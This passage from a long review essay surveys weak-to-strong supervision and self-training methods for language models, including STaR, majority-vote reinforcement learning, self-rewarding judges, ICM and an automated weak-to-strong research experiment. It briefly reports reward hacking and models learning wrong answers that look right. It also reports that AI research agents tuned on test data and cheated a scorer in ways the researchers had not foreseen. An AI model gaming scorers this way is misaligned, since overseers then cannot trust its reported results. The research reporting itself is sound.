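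Only part of the saving in training comes from GPT-2's selection, and much of it comes from how repetitive the dataset is. With GPT-4 as judge, the model trained on GPT-2's selection won about 13 more comparisons per hundred than it lost against the model trained on the full dataset. The margin was 30 when LLaMA2-7B selected its own data. A model trained on a random 5% lost 6 more per hundred than it won, so a small random sample was already nearly as good as the full set.

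Mekala, Nguyen and Shang (2024) measured difficulty by how late a model learns an example in *Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data*. They trained a small model for three passes through the data and calculated the share of each example's total drop in perplexity that came in the first pass. If perplexity falls from 20 to 14 in the first pass and ends at 8, the share is 6/12, or 0.5. They treated the examples with the lowest shares as the hardest and trained the large model on those. When a 350-million-parameter model chose data for a 13-billion-parameter one, the large model's average win rate was only 1.4 points lower than when it chose its own data. A 2.7-billion-parameter model chose about as well as the large one.

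Later work supports the method but shows that the small model has to suit the large one. *SPICE* (2026) found that models of 0.5 and 7 billion parameters can choose data for models of 70 billion or more in the same family, and that training on the chosen data matches or beats training on all of it. Choosing data for a different family worked less well. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) found that some small models chose poorly, for reasons that remain unclear. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) found that larger models generally chose better data, though in a few cases a smaller model chose better data than the target model did.

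Fine-tuning on tens of thousands of examples costs little compared with pretraining, so these savings matter most to small developers. Large developers would gain more from cheaper pretraining. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) used models of 125 million to 760 million parameters to choose pretraining data for a 760-million-parameter model. The chosen data gave much better results than random data, and the benefit began to shrink only when the selector used about a quarter of the final model's computing power. If that ratio held for frontier models, the selector would itself be expensive.

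### Correct labels on easy problems

People can often label easy problems correctly when they can't label hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, asked how much a model loses if it learns from easy examples only. They measured the supervision gap recovered:

(score after easy data − score with no training) / (score after hard data − score with no training)

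All three scores are for the same model on hard questions. If it scores 40% with no training, 50% after training on hard examples and 48% after training on easy ones, it has recovered 0.8 of the gap between no training and training on hard examples. Unlike PGR, this measure uses the strong model's score with no training as its baseline, so it is more useful for judging a capabilities gain.

On science questions, general-knowledge puzzles and arithmetic problems, Llama-2-70b usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap. "Training" here included putting eight or ten examples in the prompt. Recovery fell as the easy data got easier. For college-level science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%. Hase and colleagues think that easy examples elicit knowledge the model already has, and they warn that some of the test questions may have appeared in the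 models' pretraining data.

They then compared easy and hard labels at equal cost. If a hard label cost twice as much as an easy one, buying easy labels usually gave better results on hard questions. Easy labels could also be the better choice when hard labels were less reliable. On college science questions, this happened once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. The two-to-one price ratio is a guess, based partly on one dataset having about half as many college questions as high-school ones.

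In the 2023 chess experiment, by contrast, models trained on easy puzzles did no better on hard ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) suggests a way around this. Judging a solution is often easier than writing one, so a model that learns to judge easy solutions may be able to judge hard ones too.

"Easy-to-Hard Generalization" (Sun et al., 2024) trained a reward model on MATH problems of levels 1 to 3 to judge each step of a solution, and used it to guide reinforcement learning on problems of all five levels without giving the model any answers to levels 4 and 5. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model solved 34.0% of the test problems, compared with 33.0% for the best earlier model of this kind, which had trained on all levels. It solved 42 of the 262 hardest test problems, compared with 36 for the paper's own model fine-tuned on solutions to all levels. Another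 training method also reached 34.0% while training only on the easy questions.

The same approach worked for code. A reward model trained only on introductory problems chose the best of 16 programs written by a 34-billion-parameter model. This raised the share of problems fully solved from 8% to 13%.

These gains are small. The supervision was also stronger than it sounds, because ChatGPT wrote the worked solutions for the 34.0% model and an automatic method judged each step. The experiment therefore combined easy-to-hard training with ordinary help from a stronger model.

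### When free labels are worth using

Weak labels raise the same question of cost, and a hypothetical example shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a developer needs 10,000 labels for a task. The weak supervisor scores 60%. Free weak labels, with a PGR of 0.8, bring the student to 84%, and correct labels, with a PGR of 1, bring it to 90%. If each point is worth $5,000 to the developer, the six extra points are worth $30,000, or $3 per label. Free supervision is the better deal if a correct label costs more than $3. In general,

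break-even price = (1 − PGR) × (ceiling − supervisor score) × value of a point / number of labels

The break-even price depends heavily on the supervisor's score and the value of a point. If the supervisor scores 88%, the same PGR leaves the student only 0.4 points short of what it would score with correct labels, and free labels are the better choice if correct ones cost more than 20 cents each. If a point is worth $1 million because the model has many paying users, the developer in the first example should pay up to $600 per label. So where people can supply correct labels, the firms competing to have the best model have the most reason to keep buying them. Free labels are more attractive to smaller developers, and would do more to help them than to raise the best models' scores.

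A weak model's free labels are the better choice when nobody can supply correct ones at any price, but a PGR of 0.8 would be optimistic. That is about the best Yang, Ma and Liu got on GSM8K from filtering alone, and naive training recovered only 8% to 22% of the performance gap. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* found that a naively trained student often ends up worse than its supervisor when the new data differ from what the supervisor trained on. If PGR were −0.2 in the first example, the student would score 54% and correct labels would be worth up to $18 each.

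Weak labels are also rarely free. The Llama2-70b student had free labels for 7,000 GSM8K questions only because its supervisor had learned from 7,000 correct solutions. If the developer in the example had to buy 5,000 correct labels to train the supervisor, free supervision would save only the other 5,000, and the break-even price would double to $6. The developer might do better to train the strong model directly on those 5,000 correct labels. The saving becomes large only when one supervisor labels far more data than it learned from.

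### What these methods add to older ones

Distillation, an established way to train models on other models' outputs, usually uses a stronger model as the teacher. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* that weak-to-strong training reverses this. Yang, Ma and Liu observe that distillation mainly helps models that are less capable than the teacher. Methods in which a model learns from its own solutions usually need correct final answers to check them against. Weak-to-strong training needs neither a stronger model nor correct answers for the student's data, so it could be useful for training frontier models.

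*DC-W2S* (2026), a paper on judging biological reasoning, traces learning from unreliable labels back to work from 1979. The older methods combine conflicting labels to estimate the correct ones before training. Weak-to-strong research often leaves the errors in and relies on the student's pretraining instead. The two approaches overlap, since the agreement filter in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* also cleans labels before training.

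Many of these methods would probably exist without OpenAI's December 2023 paper. Li and colleagues took their difficulty score from a 2023 paper that some of them had written, and credit a 2020 study with using small models to choose data for small classifiers. Hase and colleagues describe the OpenAI work as concurrent with their own. The link to the OpenAI paper is stronger for *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* and *SwS*, which both adopt its setup. It is also fairly strong for Sun and colleagues, whose method improved scores in mathematics and coding and was partly funded by OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, a programme for alignment research.

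### Safety or performance

Sun and colleagues present their method as alignment work, and Hase and colleagues present theirs as a contribution to scalable oversight. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* starts from the problem of supervising superhuman models but ends with the hope of strengthening AI reasoning. All three papers measure only skills such as mathematics, coding and question answering. Hase and colleagues are open about the overlap with capabilities work. In their ethics statement, they hope for models that do well in fields such as medicine, law and engineering without much expert labour, and they mention the risk of misuse.

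Li and colleagues and Mekala and colleagues present their work as making training more efficient, and *SwS* and the paper on direct on-policy distillation aim at better or cheaper reasoning models. But Li and colleagues also give some of the only evidence here on a property related to safety, because they tested their models on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model avoids repeating common falsehoods. The models trained on data selected by GPT-2 beat the ones trained on all the data in 11 of 12 comparisons on that test, but in only 7 of 12 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This is slight evidence that the method helps safety more than capability. But Li and colleagues didn't report these scores for models trained on randomly chosen data, so the improvement may come from using less data and not from GPT-2's choices.

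Huang and colleagues ask how to "align and improve" strong models with weak supervisors, treating the two aims as one research question. That is reasonable if a model's values and skills both have to come from unreliable labels. But it also means a paper can count as progress on superalignment even if it only raises a mathematics score.

### Whether large developers use these methods

Researchers outside the leading developers ran these experiments, mostly on open models with no more than 70 billion parameters. The results show that a method can work, but a large developer would want to know whether it beats paid experts, automatic checks and the developer's existing data at the same cost. None of the main experiments above makes that comparison. The Llama3-70b result is a reason for doubt, because a better-trained model needed little beyond prompting on the two benchmarks where the older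 model had gained most.

*SwS* shows that a leading developer would have a motive to use weak labels, but not that any leading developer uses them. Better evidence would be a technical report in which a developer says it used a weaker model to label or choose training data for a stronger one, and compares the results with the alternatives. A mention of "synthetic data" would not be enough, because a stronger model, or the same model, could have written the data. A report that didn't mention weak labels would be little evidence that the developer hadn't used them, since developers have commercial reasons to keep their training methods private.

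## Models that train on their own answers

A developer whose model has no stronger teacher can also get training data from the model itself. The model answers many questions, some procedure picks out the good answers, and the model trains on those. Supervision is strong if a program compares each final answer with the correct one, even though the model wrote the training data. It is weak if the developer has no correct answers and relies on the model's most common answer, its confidence or its grading of its own answers, because the supervisor is then no better than the student.

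### Keeping the reasoning that reaches the right answer

Language models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps, but paying people to write worked solutions for training is expensive. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) produced such solutions from datasets that contain only questions and final answers.

1. Show the model about ten worked examples, then have it write reasoning and an answer for each question.
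2. Keep the reasoning that ends in the correct answer and throw away the rest.
3. For questions the model got wrong, give it the correct answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads there. Keep the successes, but leave the hint out of the training data.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on everything kept.
5. Return to step 1 with the new model, and repeat until its scores stop improving.

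Without step 3, the model would learn nothing from the questions it fails, and it would stop improving once it solved no new ones. The model stays the same size throughout, whereas the 2023 chess experiment used a chain of larger and larger models.

The model was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, it scored 36.6% when prompted with worked examples and 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. The loop raised its score to 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model thirty times larger. On the GSM8K word problems it reached only 10.7%, but this was higher than the 5.8% from fine-tuning on answers alone. These figures are the best that each run reached, so they slightly overstate the method's performance.

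Prompted with worked examples, GPT-J solved fewer than 1% of two-digit additions. After one round of training with hints it solved 32% of them, and after 16 rounds it solved 89.5% of additions with up to five digits. This looks more like creating an ability than eliciting one, although the first round was only modest fine-tuning and the distinction is no clearer here than elsewhere. The model needs some initial ability to improve this way, and GPT-2 had too little even for arithmetic.

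The procedure checks only the final answer, so even a perfect answer key is weak supervision of the reasoning. Faulty reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer is kept too. A model that guesses is right one time in five on a question with five options, and one time in two on a yes/no question. Zelikman and colleagues call the yes/no case an open problem. They also tried sampling more varied attempts, but this made the model worse because more attempts reached the correct answer by faulty steps.

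### More attempts and larger models

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues at Google DeepMind scaled up this idea with PaLM 2 models in *Beyond Human Data* (December 2023), published the same month as the OpenAI paper. The model wrote 32 solutions to each math problem or 64 programs for each coding problem. Each one was checked against an answer key or a set of tests, and the model trained on up to ten correct ones per problem. The researchers dropped the hints, which in their trials had produced many solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning.

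Accuracy on the MATH competition problems rose by about 6 points, slightly more for the larger model than for the smaller one. Training on solutions written by the model also worked better than training on solutions written by people, even when Singh and colleagues used the same 5,000 or so questions and one solution for each. So where a checker exists, a developer may not need experts to write solutions, only to supply problems and answers.

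Scores on the training problems kept rising with each round of the loop, but most of the improvement on the MATH test came in the first round. In coding, which had only 2,342 training problems, the second round made the model worse, probably because it overfit those problems.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, replaced the separate rounds with continuous reinforcement learning. At each step the model writes 16 attempts at a question, and each correct final answer earns a reward. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then makes attempts with positive values more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. These values are then rescaled.

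DeepSeek applied this to a 671-billion-parameter base model, without giving it human-written reasoning to imitate. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the result to potential already present in the pretrained model, whose training data included a great deal of mathematics and code. It also credits hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power.

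This gain is far larger than any in the weak-to-strong experiments, and it came from training with correct answers. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen large-scale training lead to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward model to get high scores without doing the task well. So the most impressive case of a model improving on its own answers shows little about weak supervision, except that a developer with a strong check will prefer that check.

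### Voting when nobody has the answer

Suppose a developer has a pile of yes/no questions and no answers. The model answers each question nine times, and the developer takes the majority as the label. If each answer has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least five of the nine are right is

Σ (k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(9−k) ≈ 0.73

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of nine. The vote is right 73% of the time, better than any single answer. If each answer has a 40% chance of being right, the same sum gives 27%, and the vote is worse than a single answer. Voting strengthens whichever way the model already leans, and training on the votes makes it lean further.

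The nine answers aren't independent in practice because they all come from one model, with the same pretraining and the same gaps. A model that is right 60% of the time on average might have an 80% chance on half the questions and a 40% chance on the other half. The vote would then be right on 98% of the first half and 27% of the second, or about 62% overall, compared with 60% without voting. Voting also doesn't help when the model gives the same answer all nine times.

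Voting works better on questions with many possible answers, because the correct answer can win with less than half the votes. If a model is right 30% of the time and its mistakes are spread over a dozen other numbers, the right number will usually get the most votes. This probably explains why the successful experiments are mostly in mathematics.

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used voting to set the rewards in reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 64 times, and an attempt earns a reward if it matches the most common answer. The model votes again during training, so the labels can improve as it does. It trained on the test questions themselves, without the correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open base model, went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science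 questions, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

Ordinary post-training of the base model would also have produced part of this gain. The instruction-tuned version of the same model, which learned from 3.1 million labelled examples, scores 83.6% on MATH-500, and training on votes took the base model to 84.2%. On AIME, training on votes did more than match the labelled training, scoring 43.3% against 16.7%, but the vote-trained model had practised on the test questions and the instruction-tuned one had not. For a developer who cares about cost, the more striking result is that the base model matched the instruction-tuned one on MATH-500 without any labels.

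### Why wrong votes can still teach

Early in the AIME run, the vote picked the correct answer for only 37% of the questions, but Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer is 8, and of ten attempts, two give 7, one gives 8 and the other seven each give a different wrong answer. The vote picks 7, but those seven attempts rightly earn nothing, so seven of the ten rewards are correct.

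This is less reassuring than it sounds, because both attempts that earned a reward were wrong. GRPO makes the problem worse. According to *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), if a fraction f of the attempts earn a reward, the algorithm pushes each of them up with a strength of

√((1 − f) / f)

In this example f is 0.2, so the strength is 2. When 80% of the attempts agree, the strength is 0.5. The model therefore learns four times as strongly from an answer that won with 20% of the attempts as from one that won with 80%, even though answers with less agreement are more likely to be wrong. *What If Consensus Lies?* proposes rewarding answers only when the vote is clear.

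Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, give a better explanation of why voting works. Training adds up the adjustments from a whole batch of questions before changing the model. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own adjustment accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The rest of the batch therefore outweighs a wrong label, unless many wrong labels push in the same direction. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but by their estimate the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

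Random errors weaken the training signal without changing its direction. If 30% of the rewards are flipped at random, 70% push the right way and 30% the wrong way, which leaves 40% of the original strength. Wilson and colleagues then flipped the same share of rewards by a rule, choosing the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, and the update no longer pointed in the original direction. Burns and colleagues had found much the same with weak labels, where student models were little affected by random mistakes but copied mistakes that depended on length.

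Across five models of up to 8 billion parameters, the updates from voting and from correct answers pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error, at all the points in training that were checked. The two methods still produced different final models, and the one trained on correct answers did better on new problems. At its best, label-free training in mathematics seems to get most of the gain, though answer keys are still useful.

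### When the votes go wrong together

The method fails badly when a model's wrong answers agree with each other. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports a run where Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, learned to answer "1" to nearly every question. Its average training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of questions whose correct answer was 1. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the AIME 2025 questions, where nearly all of its majority votes were wrong. Its answers converged until almost all of them agreed, and its accuracy dropped to zero.

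In both runs, everything the developer could measure without an answer key was improving, so nothing would have prompted them to stop early. To know when to stop, they would need outside information, even if only a small set of questions with trusted answers.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 into its five difficulty levels and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each separately. It gained 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. They attribute the smaller gain to a lack of prior knowledge, which fits the view that voting mostly helps a model answer more consistently the questions it can already sometimes get right.

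Training a model on its own answers seems to spread what it learns to other problems, as well as sharpen its existing majority answers. Wilson and colleagues looked at new problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong before training. After training, the majority answer became correct about three times as often as chance variation between samples would produce. The model apparently learned something on problems where its majority answer was right and applied it to problems where that answer had been wrong. Whether to call that elicitation is partly a matter of taste.

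### Confidence and self-judgement

Voting works only for short answers that a program can compare. For an essay or a plan, a developer can instead use the model's confidence or ask the model to grade its own work.

The simplest confidence reward is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses the logarithm of this probability. Training on this reward makes likely answers more likely. As a simplified example, suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and each round of training squares the two probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. After one round they are 69% and 31%, and after two they are 84% and 16%. This helps if the first answer is right, but if the second is right, training has made the model less likely to give it without any new evidence. Wilson and colleagues found that confidence rewards worked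 measurably less well than rewards for correct answers, because confidence rewards favour the same kind of response on every question.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had the model act as judge. They began with Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade answers. In each round:

1. The model writes four answers to each of a set of new prompts.
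2. The same model grades each answer out of five, three times over, and the researchers average the grades.
3. They pair the best answer with the worst, and train the model to prefer the best.

GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model. The trained model won 9.9% of the comparisons before any self-grading, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. Its grading also improved. Its rankings of pairs of answers agreed with human rankings 78.7% of the time at first and 81.7% at the end, although its training included no new grading examples. Yuan and colleagues stress this result because an ordinary reward model stays fixed while the model it trains gets better.

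There are good reasons to discount the gains. The average answer more than doubled in length over the same period, and judges tend to favour longer answers. The models improved little in mathematics and logical reasoning, and their GSM8K score fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. A panel of the researchers also preferred the later models in a blind comparison, but it covered only 50 prompts. Yuan and colleagues expect the effect to saturate, and they did not test safety.

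Later work supports most of this. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing self-rewarding methods do poorly on mathematics, so it has the model grade each step of a solution. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a follow-up in which the model also grades its own grading. This method agreed with human judges more than the original did, but the improvements slowed in later rounds.

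Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this failure by training Qwen3 models on their own verdicts about their GSM8K solutions and checking the solutions against an answer key that the judge never saw. The experiment discouraged the models from reasoning at length, which kept their accuracy low. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at 20%, so the models had learned to write wrong answers that looked right. A panel of three models from different families, all of which had to approve an answer, still passed 55% of the errors, and a stronger judge did not close the gap either.

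Zhou also points out that the pass rate can exceed true accuracy by at most 1 minus the accuracy, because only wrong answers can be wrongly approved. The pass rate can therefore be at most 10 points too high for a model that is right 90% of the time, and at most 80 points too high for one that is right 20% of the time. Self-grading is least trustworthy on tasks the model is bad at, which is also where a developer most needs a training signal.

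### Did these methods come from weak-to-strong research?

Weak-to-strong research probably did not cause this line of work. The main methods had appeared by December 2023, and their papers do not cite weak-to-strong research.

*STaR* appeared in March 2022, 21 months before OpenAI named weak-to-strong generalization. Zelikman and colleagues were inspired by Expert Iteration, a 2017 method in which an "apprentice" imitates a slower "expert" and then takes its place. They also suggested using majority votes in place of correct answers on datasets that have only questions. Another 2022 paper, *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, did this by fine-tuning a model on the reasoning behind its most common answers. So self-training had been published both with and without correct answers more than a year before OpenAI's work.

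The later papers cite the same earlier work. Singh and colleagues trace their method to Expert Iteration, *STaR* and several others, and do not cite Burns and colleagues, even in a revised version that cites work from 2024. Yuan and colleagues do not cite Burns and colleagues either, and published only a month after them, too soon to have borrowed much. Their motivation is very similar, though, since they start from the idea that superhuman agents will need superhuman feedback. Zuo and colleagues published sixteen months after Burns and colleagues. They cite *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* and the Self-Rewarding paper, but the only paper they cite with Burns as an author is a mathematics benchmark from 2021.

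The main result in *DeepSeek-R1* did not depend on weak-to-strong research, because the model had correct answers to train on. The training algorithm came from an earlier DeepSeek paper on mathematics.

Citations don't capture all influence, because researchers leave out things they have read and companies don't publish everything they do. The OpenAI paper may also have drawn attention or money to training on unreliable labels, which reference lists wouldn't show. Still, the line of work from *STaR* to *TTRL* would almost certainly look much the same without weak-to-strong research. The possible exceptions are the few papers, such as *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* and *SwS*, that started from the weak-to-strong setup.

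### Tasks without checkable answers

Weak-to-strong methods add little in mathematics or competitive programming, where developers can already check answers easily. They would add most on tasks such as writing, giving advice or planning a research project. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a reliable reward is hard to construct for tasks such as writing, and describes scaling up pure reinforcement learning on them as an open challenge. For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek used human-written training data and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

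Part of the training signal DeepSeek did use came from a model. It trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, which its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 had compared four times each. It kept only the pairs with a clear winner. In the last stage of training, which included this reward, the model being trained improved from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, which tests how well a model answers users' requests. Its AIME score rose by less than two points. This suggests that imperfect judgements from a model can produce a large gain in the qualities that users notice. But the same stage also used other kinds of reward, a language model also marks the ArenaHard test, and DeepSeek found that more steps with this kind of reward could lead to reward hacking.

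Alignment also depends on questions with no answer key, such as whether a model is being honest about something people can't settle, or whether a long plan is safe to carry out. The results on voting suggest that self-training will do worse on these questions than in mathematics. Many safety judgements are yes/no questions, such as whether a program contains a backdoor, so wrong votes all go to the same answer and errors don't cancel within a question. If the model also tends to miss the same kind of backdoor every time, its errors won't cancel across questions either. Label-free training may therefore help with skills sooner than with safety judgements, which is the wrong order for differential progress.

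A separate weak supervisor might do better, because it may not make the same mistakes as the student. The agreement filter in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* used this difference, but only on open-ended answers, and Zhou's three judges from different families still accepted more than half of the errors they were shown. People may be more independent of the student than another language model, but they are easier to persuade on subjects they don't understand.

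If researchers found a way to train reliably on such tasks, firms would have reason to use it too, since judging a business plan also means evaluating long, open-ended work without an answer key.

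## Tests in production training and in automated research

Most of the experiments described so far used open models in research settings. In 2025, however, Anthropic researchers trained Claude models on the company's own data without human labels. In 2026, they had AI agents search for better weak-to-strong methods, then tried one of the resulting methods on a production model.

### Labels that predict one another

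In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained models on labels the models generated themselves. They describe this as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak supervisor. Two of the researchers, Collin Burns and Jan Leike, also worked on the 2023 OpenAI paper.

Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts with unlabelled examples, such as proposed solutions to maths problems, and looks for the set of true/false labels that fits together best. To measure the fit, the model sees all the other examples with their labels and predicts the label of the one left out. The score adds up the results over all the examples:

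Σ log P(label of example i | example i, all the other labelled examples)

Suppose the model gives the labels of three examples probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. The logarithms add up to −0.43. If changing one label lowers the probabilities to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, the sum falls to −1.78, so the first set of labels is better. Labels that follow one concept the model understands, such as "this solution is correct", are easy to predict from one another.

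Giving every example the same label would also make the labels easy to predict. The researchers therefore add simple logical rules and subtract a penalty when labels break them. For example, two solutions to the same problem can't both be correct if their final answers differ. There are too many sets of labels to try them all, so ICM searches as follows.

1. Give random labels to about eight examples.
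2. Pick another example, show the model the labelled ones, and give the new example the label that the model finds most likely.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try the combinations that obey the rules and keep the one with the best score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, keep the change only with some probability, which is lower for larger falls and shrinks as the search goes on.
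5. Return to step 2, sometimes picking an example that already has a label so that the search can correct early mistakes.

ICM usually takes two to four runs of the model per label, so it needs little compute. It compares a model's labels across different questions, whereas voting compares the model's answers to the same question. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that ICM, debate between models and repeated bootstrapping all work in much the same way, by looking for the set of answers to which a pretrained model gives the highest joint probability.

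If that is right, ICM should fail when the model has no suitable concept to find. Wen and colleagues tested this with pairs of poems, where they counted the poem that mentioned the sun as the better one. The model had no way to know about this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing.

### How the model's labels compare with human ones

On standard tests, ICM matched training on correct labels at judging whether answers were true and whether solutions to maths word problems were right. On a third task, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, it beat training on human labels. Those labels are a fairly low standard, because they came from a crowdsourced dataset with only one person's judgement per example.

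Wen and colleagues also tried a task at which language models are much better than people, identifying which of two blog posts a man wrote. Hired people were right about 60% of the time. The model reached 80% with ICM, the same as with correct labels, and did much worse when trained on the human labels. This is a small version of the situation that weak-to-strong research studies, and here the model did better without the weak supervisor's labels.

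The production test is more relevant to a developer. Wen and colleagues took nearly 400,000 examples from the preference data Anthropic used to train Claude 3.5 Haiku, and ignored the human labels. They used ICM to label 6,000 of them, trained a first reward model on those, had it label the rest, and trained a final reward model on everything. The final model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, while a reward model trained on the human labels for the same data scored 72.2%.

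They then used each reward model to train an assistant from the pretrained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The reward model Anthropic had used for Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the assistant trained without human labels higher than the human-supervised one in 60% of comparisons. But both were far worse than the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant. Anthropic had trained the released model for much longer, on more data and with a better reward model. The test shows that training without human labels can work on production data, but not that it would improve a finished product.

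A later comparison in the paper's appendix suggests it might not. With Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model, a reward model trained on 5,000 human-labelled pairs beat ICM on average. Much of the difference came from two difficult test sets, one of chat and one of maths, where most of the reward models scored close to chance and the one trained on human labels reached 66%. ICM was still better when human labels were scarce. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a reward model trained on 5,000 unlabelled pairs did 15.2% better than one trained on 512 human-labelled pairs, and with Claude 4 Sonnet it did 6% better.

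So in these tests the advantage of label-free training shrank as the model got stronger. Wen and colleagues expect the trend to reverse once models are broadly superhuman. Until then, the method seems useful where good labels are expensive, but a leading developer with thousands of expert labels would do better to use them.

### Where label-free training fails

Wen and colleagues' main tests used tasks where the desired concept was prominent in the model. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested harder cases on Llama models. Instead of ICM, they used a related method that needs less compute and often gives labels of similar accuracy. In this method, the model labels examples, then repeatedly relabels them with its own previous labels in the prompt. They also tested several methods that read the answer from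 the model's internal activity.

In one test, the researchers asked whether political statements were true, but most of the methods sorted the statements by political leaning. In another, the model had to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. Label-free methods did poorly even when half of the training examples were malicious, and often did worse when malicious examples were rare or missing, as they would be in practice. The third test mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which the researchers hoped the model would be unsure about. The repeated-labelling method ended up marking every politically liberal opinion as correct.

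No method did well on all three challenges. Spotting rare malicious behaviour is one of the main things safety researchers want, while firms training a chatbot usually have plenty of ordinary examples of good and bad replies. Label-free training may therefore be ready for products before it is ready for safety. The evidence is indirect, since Canavan and colleagues were looking for failures and did not compare safety tasks with equally difficult skill tasks. They also warn that a developer without correct labels might not notice a failure.

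### Agents that do weak-to-strong research

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 did the research as agents. Each agent could write code, train models and decide what to try next without a person directing it, and could read the other agents' findings and code. Their goal was to raise the performance gap recovered (PGR) when a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion on choosing the better of two chat replies.

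Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked 800 hours in total, and their computing and model use cost about $18,000.

Small choices about how to run the agents made a large difference. They did best when each started with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as combining weak supervision with label-free methods. Otherwise, they soon converged on similar ideas. They did worse with a fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding and testing, because it stopped them from running a quick, small test of an idea before committing to it.

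The 0.97 probably overstates what the methods can do. The agents could submit predictions for scoring without limit, so they were effectively tuning their methods on the test data. Some also cheated the scorer in ways the researchers had not foreseen, though Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. The human baseline is also weaker than it might seem, because the two researchers tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones.

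A fairer test is whether the methods work on tasks that the agents did not optimise. The researchers applied two of the best methods to judging maths solutions and code, changing only the methods' settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the news post that accompanied the research, reports a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code for the best method. The second method reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on the answers the strong model gave before training, which were much poorer on code.

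### How one of the methods works

The technical post describes five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. One of them, EM Posterior, estimates how reliable each weak label is before the student trains on it. It scored 0.78.

1. Ask the untrained strong model which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders of the two replies. Its average leaning becomes its initial opinion.
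2. For each example, record how confident the weak supervisor was, how strongly the strong model leaned, whether its leaning changed with the wording, and whether the two models agreed.
3. Use these features to estimate how often the weak supervisor is wrong on examples of each kind. No correct labels are needed, because the method looks for the error rates that best explain the weak labels, given the strong model's opinions.
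4. Combine the weak label with the strong model's opinion to get a new probability for each example, and make the less certain ones less extreme.
5. Train the student on the new probabilities. Then use its predictions to repeat the estimate of the error rates, recompute the labels and train again.

Step 4 uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 30% chance of being better, and the weak supervisor chose A. On examples like this one, the weak supervisor chooses A 80% of the time when A really is better and 40% of the time when it isn't. The new probability is

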